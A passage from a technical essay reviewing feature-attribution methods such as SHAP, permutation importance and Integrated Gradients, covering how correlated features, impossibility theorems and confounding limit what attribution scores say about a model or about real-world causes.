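Conditional SHAP is also difficult to compute because it needs a distribution for the missing features given every possible set of known ones. One method averages over the training cases that most resemble the case being explained. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, a study of brain scans, note that this works best when only about three features are known, since close matches become rare as that number grows. Other methods train a second model to fill in the missing features, but that model makes its own errors.

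A published chart labelled only "SHAP" may show either marginal or conditional values, and it can be unclear which of them the software computed. Kumar and colleagues classify TreeSHAP as conditional, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the marginal values. Janzing and colleagues report that the public software has since switched its tree method to marginal values.

In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) try to avoid the choice by splitting each conditional score into the feature's direct effect on the model and an effect that passes through features that depend on it. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the 1/4 for $x_1$ is all direct, while the 1/4 for $x_2$ all passes through $x_1$.

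Michiels and colleagues imagine a court where $x_1$ is a record of reoffending and $x_2$ is race. An undivided conditional score would make a model that never uses race appear to use it, and splitting the score into direct and indirect parts prevents this. In their second example, a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. They suggest that a patient can learn from the indirect part that losing weight could lower the risk. That follows only if weight affects heart rate, which the scores can't establish.

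### Shuffling and impossible inputs

Permutation importance also evaluates the model on impossible inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The importance score for pregnancy then depends partly on the model's predictions for pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch tested this on data they generated from a linear formula with ten features. Five features had a weight of 1, four had weights between 0.5 and 1.5, and one had no effect. They gave two of the features with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9 and kept the rest independent. On 2,000 cases, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2.

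A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is closely correlated with it. On a plot of $x_1$ against $x_2$, the training cases lie in a band along the diagonal, and two corners are empty. A random forest predicts the outcome for a new point in those corners by averaging the outcomes of training cases that fall in the same leaf of each tree. Some of these cases match the new point on $x_1$ and others match it on $x_2$, so the forest's predictions there change with $x_2$ even though the outcome doesn't. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into the corners, which raises the error and makes the irrelevant feature look important.

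Correlation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Kropiunig and Sørensen warn that shuffling a feature may hardly reduce accuracy if other features carry the same information. In Janzing and colleagues' example, a model that outputs $x_1$ has a mean squared error of 1/2 when $x_1$ is shuffled. A model that outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has an error of only 1/8 when either input is shuffled, because the unshuffled copy halves each prediction error. So whether correlation inflates or deflates a feature's score depends on how the model divides its weight between the copies and how it behaves where there are no data.

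Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining, or shuffling it only among cases that are otherwise similar. The title of a later version of their paper, written with Zhou, states the drawback that variable importance requires "at least one more model". Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer further variants. One replaces the feature with a "knockoff", an artificial column that keeps the feature's correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome.

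All of these avoid most of the impossible inputs, but they now measure what a feature adds to the others. If two features are exact copies, each scores zero, even when the model needs the information they share. Deleting both columns because of those zeros would then ruin the model.

### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In June 2026 Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England, published a larger test in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog (which gives its authors' views, not the Bank's). They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20 and a smaller number of pairs were more strongly correlated. They describe this pattern of correlation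 as typical of credit and economic data.

They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which adds up many small decision trees) and a neural network. They analyzed each model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They compared each method's ranking of the features with their ranking by true weight, using a coefficient that is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

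With independent features, the agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median agreement for the top ten features typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour.

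Their design doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it compares the scores with the weights that generated the data rather than with what each fitted model uses. Low agreement could mean that the method misdescribed the model, or that the model learned something other than the true weights and the method described it correctly. For example, if the outcome depends on $x_1$ but a model has learned to use its near-copy $x_2$, faithful scores will rank $x_2$ first, and the test will count that as a mistake.

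The linear regressions could help separate the two explanations. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, however correlated the features are. Marginal SHAP and partial dependence also follow the coefficients in a linear model. If the features have similar spreads and 50,000 rows are enough to estimate the weights well, three of the four methods should score close to 1 on the linear regressions even with correlated features. If they scored much lower, the regression probably estimated the weights poorly, perhaps because of heavy noise or a few near-duplicate features. The post's chart shows the four models separately, but its text gives one range for all of them.

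A simpler check is to apply the methods to the true formula, as if it were a fifth model. When Hooker and Mentch did this, permutation methods no longer overrated the correlated features.

I would also be careful with the claim that "even mildly correlated" features cause the trouble. A correlation of 0.2 is mild for one pair, but 50 features make 1,225 pairs and the effects add up. For example, 25 independent features that each correlate at 0.2 with a twenty-sixth can together determine it exactly. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, which had only one correlated pair, the distortion from weak correlations disappeared in larger samples, of up to 5,000 rows. The Bank staff's results are probably due in large part to the stronger correlations, or to many weak ones acting together.

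Still, the simulation tests the full process from data to model to score. Anyone who reads the scores as facts about borrowers or the economy relies on that process, so the drop in agreement is a warning to them. It is less relevant to a bank's auditor, who wants to know what one particular model does.

### Equally good models, different rankings

The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ are equally accurate, and which one a training run produces may depend only on the random seed. Kropiunig and Sørensen describe how brain imaging models with similar accuracy can likewise rely on different correlated features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

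Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that it makes a good feature ranking mathematically impossible. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint by three independent researchers. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
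- It is complete if it never declares a tie.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. The ranking then contradicts one model's scores, so it isn't faithful.

The proof is valid but close to a restatement of its assumption. If two models order the features differently, no single list can match both. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple, and they have checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it can't show that the assumption holds for a given dataset.

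The assumption is plausible when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the data looking the same. Caraker and colleagues claim that it holds for standard training methods whenever features correlate at all. Their argument relies on the training method treating all columns alike, but that makes both orders equally likely only if the two features also have the same relationship to the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ correlates with it at 0.5. With plenty of data, any decent model will rank $x_1$ first every time. They concede that one step, which rules out exact ties between scores, is informal.

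Their numerical predictions are rough too. For gradient boosting, their basic formula implies that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature in a group gets 5.26 times the score of the others. When they counted how often the trees used each feature, the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The empirical claim matters more in practice. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and for one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset the order flipped in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. These figures need independent confirmation, but any team can check its own model by retraining it a few times with different seeds. Switching to conditional SHAP helps only partly. It would give the same scores to models with identical predictions, but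 retrained models usually differ slightly, which is enough to reverse the order of features with nearly equal scores.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of about 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. On artificial data, this reduced the rate of reversals from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. They promise less than 1 per cent in their summary, and one pair of features in breast cancer data still reversed about 30 per cent of the time with 25 models. An average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and the other 24 models are irrelevant to an applicant whom one particular model turned down. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and they suggest debugging a deployed model with its own scores, reported with a warning about instability.

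### Scoring groups instead of features

Another response is to score dependent features as a group. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the features' individual scores and reporting the total. *groupShapley* (2021) instead computes Shapley values with whole groups as the players, which can give different results. In the example with the duplicate column, adding the conditional scores of $b$ and $c$ gives 1.17. Treating them as one player gives 1.25 and returns the score of $a$ to 1.75, which removes the problem that Kumar and colleagues found.

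Grouping also works well on Janzing and colleagues' example. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, the group scores 1/2 with either marginal or conditional filling-in for all four models, including the one that returns 11 for (1, 0). The group is always entirely known or entirely missing, so the models are never evaluated on the impossible combinations. Grouping also greatly reduces computation, since fifty features have about $10^{15}$ combinations and five groups have only 32.

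Cickovic and Serafino also think that attribution would need scores for groups of features, such as credit behaviour and demographics, to be genuinely useful, although their post ends by suggesting a move beyond attribution, to examining how a model's outputs change under structured "what if" changes to its inputs. They note that modern workflows rarely group features and that, with many correlated variables, defining the groups can become a research task. In their own data, most pairs of features correlate weakly and a few correlate strongly, so there is no natural place to draw the boundaries. Wherever one draws them, the groups will still correlate with each other, and one will still have to choose between marginal and conditional SHAP for the groups.

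Features may also need to be grouped because they interact. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that build each prediction by adding up separate contributions. It proves that models with one contribution per feature can't reproduce some simple formulas in which features are multiplied together, but models with one contribution per group can reproduce them exactly if the groups match the formula's terms. The paper calls such features correlated, but the proof concerns features that act together in the formula, and these may be independent in the data. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent inputs to $2a+b+2ab$, the $2ab$ term belongs to the pair, but grouping by correlation would separate them.

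The main drawback of grouping is that the score doesn't show which feature in the group matters. Sometimes nothing is lost, because no one could have determined that from the data. But a rejected applicant who hears that "financial circumstances" counted against them doesn't know whether to pay off a debt or borrow less. And if the court in Michiels and colleagues' example put race and reoffending in one group because they correlate, the group's score would be the same whether the model used the defendant's criminal record or race.

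## What a score says about the model's response to a change

Suppose a lender's model has turned down an application, and the applicant asks what would happen if one entry on the form were different. This is a narrow causal question because it concerns only whether the model's output would change, and in which direction, not whether the applicant would become more likely to repay. Attribution scores do not necessarily answer it. A positive score may not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero may not mean that the feature makes no difference.

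Both readings can fail, even for a model with a single input. One example is $f(x)=x(4-x)$, with $x=0$, where the model returns 0, as the reference. If the scores must add up to the prediction minus the reference output, the single feature's score must be $f(x)-f(0)$.

| $x$ | Output | Score | Slope at $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

At $x=3$ the score is positive, but raising $x$ to 3.5 lowers the output to 1.75. At $x=4$ the score is zero, but the output is more sensitive to $x$ there than in either of the other rows. The inputs 1 and 3 have the same output and the same score, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output at 1 and lowers it at 3.

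The score at 3 correctly measures how the output at 3 compares with the output at 0, but not how the output would respond to a change from 3. If $x$ were the number of credit cards an applicant holds, someone with three cards might see the +3, take out a fourth and lose all three points.

### Why the scores can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They treat reading the scores as a statistical test between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The reader sees the scores for one input and has to choose between the hypotheses, and may use a random procedure to do so.

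Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take each at its lowest value over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no way of reading the scores can do better:

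$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness is the sum property of Shapley values, with the average prediction taken over the reference data.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a feature's distance from its reference value by the model's average slope along the straight line from the reference to the input. Conditional SHAP fails the linearity condition when features correlate, because a feature the model doesn't use can then get credit. It still has the same limitation when features are independent, because it is then identical to marginal SHAP.

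The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes (one training case is enough). The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

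The score depends partly on the model's outputs at the reference points, which may be far from the input. The proof changes those outputs, which can move the score to any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input. For example, if we alter $x(4-x)$ only near 0, so that it returns 10 there, its score at 3 drops from 3 to −7. The same method can produce a rising model and a falling model with identical scores, such as $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x(4-x)$ at $x=3$. Both return 3 and both score 3, so even the score and the prediction together don't show which model is rising. With more features, the two models can ignore all the others, which then score zero in both.

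The result of Caraker and colleagues is about rankings across retrained models, whereas here the reader can't tell how even a single fixed model responds to a change.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of scores. One is advice to applicants (algorithmic recourse). They define the right advice by comparing the model's average output just above the feature's current value with its average output just below. A model whose output rises with the feature can have the same scores as one whose output falls, so the scores alone can't establish whether the applicant should raise or lower the feature.

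Attribution scores are also used to find spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A model whose output doesn't respond to the watermark can have the same scores as one whose output does. So a score of zero doesn't rule out that the model relies on the watermark, and a large score doesn't prove that small changes to the watermark would affect the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticize a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem doesn't quite reach this case. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, and the proof needs reference points outside the range of changes, which an on/off feature doesn't have. They say themselves that the proof would extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. (A zero can still mislead with on/off features,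 but for a different reason, which comes up below.)

For small enough changes, the gradient, which is the slope of the model at the input, always gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for the question of whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing however small the change is, because they still depend on the distant reference. But the gradient may not predict the effect of a larger change. At $x=1$ in the example, the gradient is +2, yet raising $x$ to 4 lowers the output from 3 to 0.

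### Are the bad cases rare?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so one contrived pair of models is enough to prove it. The models people train may look nothing like that pair. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, since the training data or method might add structure that makes the scores more informative. They respond with an average-case result and a set of experiments.

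The average-case result is that, for models $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope at $x=1$ differ in sign between a quarter and half of the time. For example, take $n=2$ and let the reference values spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The slope at $x=1$ is $2a-1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 1/2. The score is $a/4-1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above 4. About 31 per cent of draws fall between 1/2 and 4, where the output rises with $x$ but the score is negative.

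The score also depends on the average of the reference values, so the result needs a condition that its published statement omits. The bounds hold if that average is zero. If instead every reference value is 0.8, which the stated conditions allow when $n=2$, the signs disagree only about 2 per cent of the time. The result also assumes that $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution, which is not how models are trained. It shows that failures can be common in a very simple family of models, but not that they are common in practice.

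The experiments are more relevant because they use neural networks trained on real data. Five of the eight datasets are tables, including credit approvals and the chemistry of wines, and three contain small images. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test cases. They changed one feature at a time to 20 values within a tenth of its range on either side of the original value, and ran the model on each. The outputs showed the true direction of the response and whether the model was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried 40 thresholds, predicting the direction from whether the score exceeded the threshold and the sensitivity from whether the score's absolute value did.

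SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, LIME and the gradient sometimes did much better than chance. LIME's altered copies stayed close to the original here, so its weights roughly measured the local slope. On the images, every method performed close to chance. The task may have been unusually hard there because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel by a tenth of its range has very little effect on most image classifiers.

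Part of SHAP's failure in the experiments probably comes from how its scores were interpreted. SHAP measures departures from the average, so in the school example a below-average grade in Portuguese gets a negative score, even though a higher grade would raise the predicted mathematics grade. Anyone who takes the sign of the score as the direction of the response will therefore be wrong about every pupil below the average, even though the model is linear. Dividing the score by the pupil's Portuguese grade minus the average corrects this and gives the exact slope.

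The experiments used the raw scores without this step. One finding fits the explanation rather well. Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the reference was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so the sign can't flip with that reference. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible way of reading the scores.

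The experiments partly answer the reply by showing that taking the raw sign of a SHAP score as advice fails on ordinary trained networks as well as on contrived ones. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses scores in much this way. It is still unclear how much a more careful reader could learn from the same scores, especially for tabular data, where they suspect that the trained models are often quite simple.

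### What a zero means

People are more likely to act on a score of zero than on any other score, by dropping the feature or declaring that the model doesn't use it. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort attribution methods by the kind of irrelevance a zero is supposed to indicate. For Shapley values, the kind of irrelevance depends on the value function.

| Value function | The score must be zero if |
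|---|---|
| Absent features set to a fixed reference | the model ignores the feature, or the feature is at its reference value |
| Marginal | the model ignores the feature |
| Conditional | the feature never changes the expected prediction, whichever others are known |
| Predictive performance (as in SAGE) | the feature never improves the model's accuracy, whichever others are available |

In every row, a feature that meets the condition gets a zero, but a zero doesn't prove that the feature meets the condition. A Shapley value is an average, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. They can also cancel in Integrated Gradients. For example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 4, the slope of $x(4-x)$ is positive for the first half and negative for the second, so the total is zero.

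*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how bad this can get, using a small model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. All four combinations are equally likely. If $x_1$ is 1, the model returns 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1$ is 0, it returns 3/2 when $x_2$ is 1 and −1/2 when $x_2$ is 0. The average output is 3/4, and the case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

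When $x_1$ is added first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. When $x_2$ is added first, it raises the expected output to 5/4, and $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. So $x_1$ has a score of zero and $x_2$ has a score of 1/4, even though changing $x_1$ alone takes the output from 1 to 3/2 and changing $x_2$ alone has no effect on this prediction. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores here because the inputs are independent.

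It is unclear how often cancellation happens in real models. Raskutti and colleagues present it as a logical possibility and don't claim that it is common. Exact cancellation takes something of a coincidence. Partial cancellation, where a feature with large effects in both directions gets a small score, seems much more likely, and it would mislead anyone who keeps only the top ten features.

Features that could be dropped without hurting the prediction can also get scores well above zero. Suppose that $x_1$ influences $x_2$, which influences $x_3$, which influences the outcome. Once $x_3$ is available, $x_1$ adds nothing to the prediction. Its Shapley value for predictive performance is still positive, because it helps in all the combinations that lack both $x_2$ and $x_3$. When Raskutti and colleagues simulated chains like this, SAGE rated the upstream features as important.

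MinShap, a method that takes a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average one, correctly gave the upstream features zero. But it also gave zero to every feature in datasets where the features matter only in pairs, since each member of a pair adds nothing without the other.

Gradients can also be misleadingly close to zero. Raskutti and colleagues computed them for images of the handwritten digit 0 and found that they were close to zero across the whole picture for the images the network classified most confidently. The output had levelled off, so a tiny change to any pixel made almost no difference, but that doesn't mean the network wasn't using the digit.

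### Small classifiers with misleading scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, go further and argue that the use of Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". They start from a logical definition, in which an explanation of a prediction is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

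The example has four on/off features. The classifier returns 1 if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. Keeping $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees this output whatever $x_1$ is, and no other minimal set does. By the logical definition, $x_1$ is therefore irrelevant and the other three are relevant. Switching any one of those three to 1 changes the output, while switching $x_1$ does not.

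With all 16 inputs equally likely, the irrelevant feature $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 0.172, the largest of the four. Each of the other three features has a score of −0.120.

The arithmetic behind the score of $x_1$ is reasonable. Three of the 16 inputs give a 1, so the average output is 3/16. All three have $x_1$ at 0, so learning that $x_1$ is 0 doubles the expected output to 3/8. This is true of the classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to change.

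Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. Calculated from their totals, this happened in about 10 per cent of individual predictions. An irrelevant feature had the largest score of all, as in the example, in 1.9 per cent of functions and about 0.16 per cent of predictions. A relevant feature scored zero in about 4 per cent of predictions.

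Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so the percentages may not carry over to trained models. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that functions with misleading scores exist for any number of features above two or three. The problem is therefore not confined to functions with very few features, but the proof doesn't show what share of larger models is affected.

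The more basic objection is that the logical definition of relevance is one choice among several. Under this definition, $x_1$ is irrelevant in the four-feature example because it plays no part in keeping the output at 0 or in the smallest changes that would turn the output to 1. But suppose someone plans to switch $x_2$ to 1. This changes the output if $x_1$ is 0 but not if $x_1$ is 1, so that person has reason to care about $x_1$. Raskutti and colleagues explicitly decline to look for a universally correct definition of importance, and that seems right here. The counterexamples show that SHAP scores don't measure logical relevance, but the scores may still measure something else.

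Still, anyone who takes a high score to mean that changing the feature will change the prediction is relying on something close to the logical definition, so the counterexamples are a serious problem for them. The two-input model above is worse for SHAP than the four-feature one, because SHAP gives zero to the only feature whose value guarantees the output, which is also the only feature that can change the output by itself.

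Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the value function with one based on logical explanations. For instance, a set of features could be worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the four-feature example, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ would then score 1/3 each and $x_1$ would score zero. These scores agree with the logical definition, but they no longer measure the direction or size of a feature's effect on the output.

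Minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction can also be hard to compute, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible setting of the other features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes an alternative measure that requires a list of all these sets, and concedes that the list will be difficult to obtain for complex models.

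### Running the model on the change itself

The simplest way to find out what the model would do with a different input is to run it on that input. An applicant who wants to know whether a smaller loan would be approved needs only one extra run of the model. This requires no attribution, and the answer is exact for that change.

It takes more runs to establish that no change within some range would matter. The procedure that Bilodeau and colleagues analyze tries random values in the range and reports a dependence if any of them moves the output by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. It never raises a false alarm. If one knows a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change, then after $n$ runs the chance of catching a real dependence on one feature is at least

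$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, a range of 5 per cent and a threshold of 1 per cent, five runs are enough for a 92 per cent chance. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach won't work for a whole image. But 20,000 runs is not extreme for attribution. For the tables in their own experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP scores with 500 combinations of features and 100 background cases, which takes up to 50,000 runs per prediction.

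The guarantee depends on $L$, which is rarely known for a large neural network. Without it, negative results are only moderately reassuring, because the model's output could have a narrow spike between the values tried. Direct querying also requires users to specify which changes they care about. Bilodeau and colleagues see this as a benefit, and mainly advise defining the task before choosing a method. It is less convenient for someone who has no particular change in mind and hoped to find one from the scores. A sensible compromise is to use the scores to pick candidate changes and then test them on the model.

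Changing one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model approves a loan if either income or savings is high, and an applicant has both. Lowering either one alone leaves the approval in place, so a simple what-if test would suggest that neither matters. SHAP handles this case quite well because it also measures the effect of income when savings are unknown.

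Formal definitions of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular outcome rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that kind, are also meant to handle such cases. The definitions vary, but roughly, income can count as a cause of the approval if changing it would change the decision under some suitable setting of the other inputs. In this case, it would if savings were low.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes ReX, a tool that applies this framework to images by highlighting the features that are sufficient to cause the model's classification. On one brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancerous, the highlighted area largely coincided with the tumour. On another, which the model also classified correctly, ReX highlighted the eyeball. The eyeball doesn't cause the tumour, and CHAI stresses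 that the causal claim is only about the model. Researchers now often remove eyes and skulls from such images before training because models pick up on them so frequently.

CHAI also warns against interpreting SHAP or LIME scores causally, which is slightly too strong for marginal SHAP. Janzing and colleagues interpret each contribution to the score as the effect of setting one of the program's inputs. But the score averages many such effects, and the average may not match the effect of the one change a user has in mind.

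Methods like ReX also have limits. To check whether one part of an image is sufficient, a program has to replace the rest with something, so the result can depend on the replacement, much as SHAP scores depend on the reference. An image also has too many possible regions to check them all, so any practical method must search selectively and may miss a smaller region that would have been sufficient.

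## When a score can be read as a cause in the world

A score can describe a lender's model perfectly and still be misleading about what makes people repay their loans. Training rewards a model for using anything that helps it predict, which includes confounded features such as coffee and effects such as sneezing as well as causes. Colliders are easier to overlook because they can make a feature useful even when it has no connection with the outcome.

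### A simulated subscription business

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* shows how badly confounding can mislead a reader of SHAP scores. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, the lead author of SHAP, wrote the article at Microsoft. They simulate a company that wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. Because they wrote the formulas that generate the data, they know each feature's true effect on renewal.

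Their gradient boosting model uses eight features of 10,000 simulated customers. How much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into also affect renewal, but they are not among the model's inputs. The table shows the five features whose results they discuss.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
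| State of the economy | positive | positive | none |
| Sales calls | positive | positive but too small | part of the effect passes through another feature |
| Ad spending | none | positive | it stands in for real causes |
| Discount | small, positive | negative | hidden need for the product |
| Bugs reported | none | positive | hidden need for the product |

Discount, ad spending and bugs reported have the largest mean absolute SHAP scores of the eight features. A manager who read those scores as causal effects would be wrong about all three.

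Customers who need the product renew more often. They also use it more, so they find and report more bugs, which makes bug reports correlate with renewal. Discounts correlate with cancellation because sales staff offer the biggest ones to customers who seem least interested. Both patterns are fine in a model that the finance department uses only to forecast revenue. They become a problem when a second team uses the model's attribution scores to decide what to change, and mistakenly concludes that bugs cause customers to renew.

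The score for ad spending is misleading for a different reason. The company directs its advertising at heavy users and people who upgraded recently, who renew more often anyway. The model has the usage and upgrade figures, so it could have predicted renewals without ad spending. But its training favours simple models, and using one number that summarizes two causes is simpler than using two numbers. Dillon and colleagues point out that this mistake is harder to catch than the one about bugs because people already expect advertising to work.

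The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because nothing else in the simulation influences the economy or shares a cause with it. Features like that are rare outside experiments.

### What causal estimation can repair

Double machine learning estimates an effect when the data include all the confounders. To estimate the effect of ad spending, one model predicts each customer's ad spending from the other features, and a second model predicts renewal from the same features. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values leaves the parts of ad spending and renewal that the other features didn't predict. If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than predicted should also renew more than predicted. Dillon and colleagues correctly found no evidence of this (p = 0.85).

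For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. The method can only adjust for variables in the table, and the customer's need for the product isn't one of them. Better software won't fix this, so the company would have to measure need or give discounts at random. Sometimes an existing rule can partly substitute for an experiment. If every account above a certain monthly revenue gets a discount, for example, customers just above and just below that threshold should be similar in other ways, and comparing them gives an estimate of the discount's effect.

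Part of the measured effect of sales calls passes through another feature, the customer's total interactions with the company. When the model includes both features, most of the credit goes to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the scores came closer to the true effect. Adjusting for interactions with double machine learning would not have corrected the scores, because it removes the part of the effect that passes through interactions.

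An analyst should adjust for the confounders of ad spending but not for the consequences of sales calls. Confounders and consequences can produce much the same correlations, so the analyst needs some knowledge of how the business works to tell them apart.

### Conditions for a causal reading

Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie worked out when a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021). The height of the plot at a value $x$ of one feature is

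$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\sum_z f(x,z)\,P(z),$$

where $z$ is a combination of values of all the other features and $P(z)$ is how common that combination is. Judea Pearl's back-door formula for the average outcome after an intervention that sets the feature to $x$ is the same sum, with the true average outcome $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,z]$ in place of the model's output $f(x,z)$.

The plot therefore shows the effect of the intervention if two conditions hold. The model's predictions must be close to the true average outcome, and the other features must satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. This criterion requires that none of them be an effect of the plotted feature. Together they must also block every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into that feature, such as the path from coffee back to smoking and on to lung cancer. So Zhao and Hastie ask for a model that predicts well and enough outside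 knowledge to draw a causal diagram before anyone interprets the plot.

In the subscription example, discount fails the criterion because need is missing from the table, and sales calls fail it because interactions are one of their effects. Ad spending passes because the table includes everything that influences it apart from chance. But the model wrongly predicts different chances of renewal for customers with the same usage and upgrade date when only ad spending differs.

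The same conditions apply to marginal SHAP, whose value for a single known feature is the height of the partial dependence plot at that point. But Shapley values also use larger sets of known features, and each of those sets must meet the conditions too. If one feature in the table causes another, the set that contains only the cause does not meet them. In general, then, marginal SHAP scores reflect full causal effects only when no feature causes any other and the requirements about confounders and accuracy are also met.

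Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to adjust for a feature should usually do so. They argue that unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, while too little adjustment tends to produce apparent effects that aren't real. This is reasonable advice for confounders, but adjusting for a collider can also make an effect appear where none exists.

### Breakfast before a blood test

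Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows the simplified formula

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U.$$

Here $C$ is the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and 15 per cent of patients have it. $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. What people eat for breakfast is independent of whether they have diabetes.

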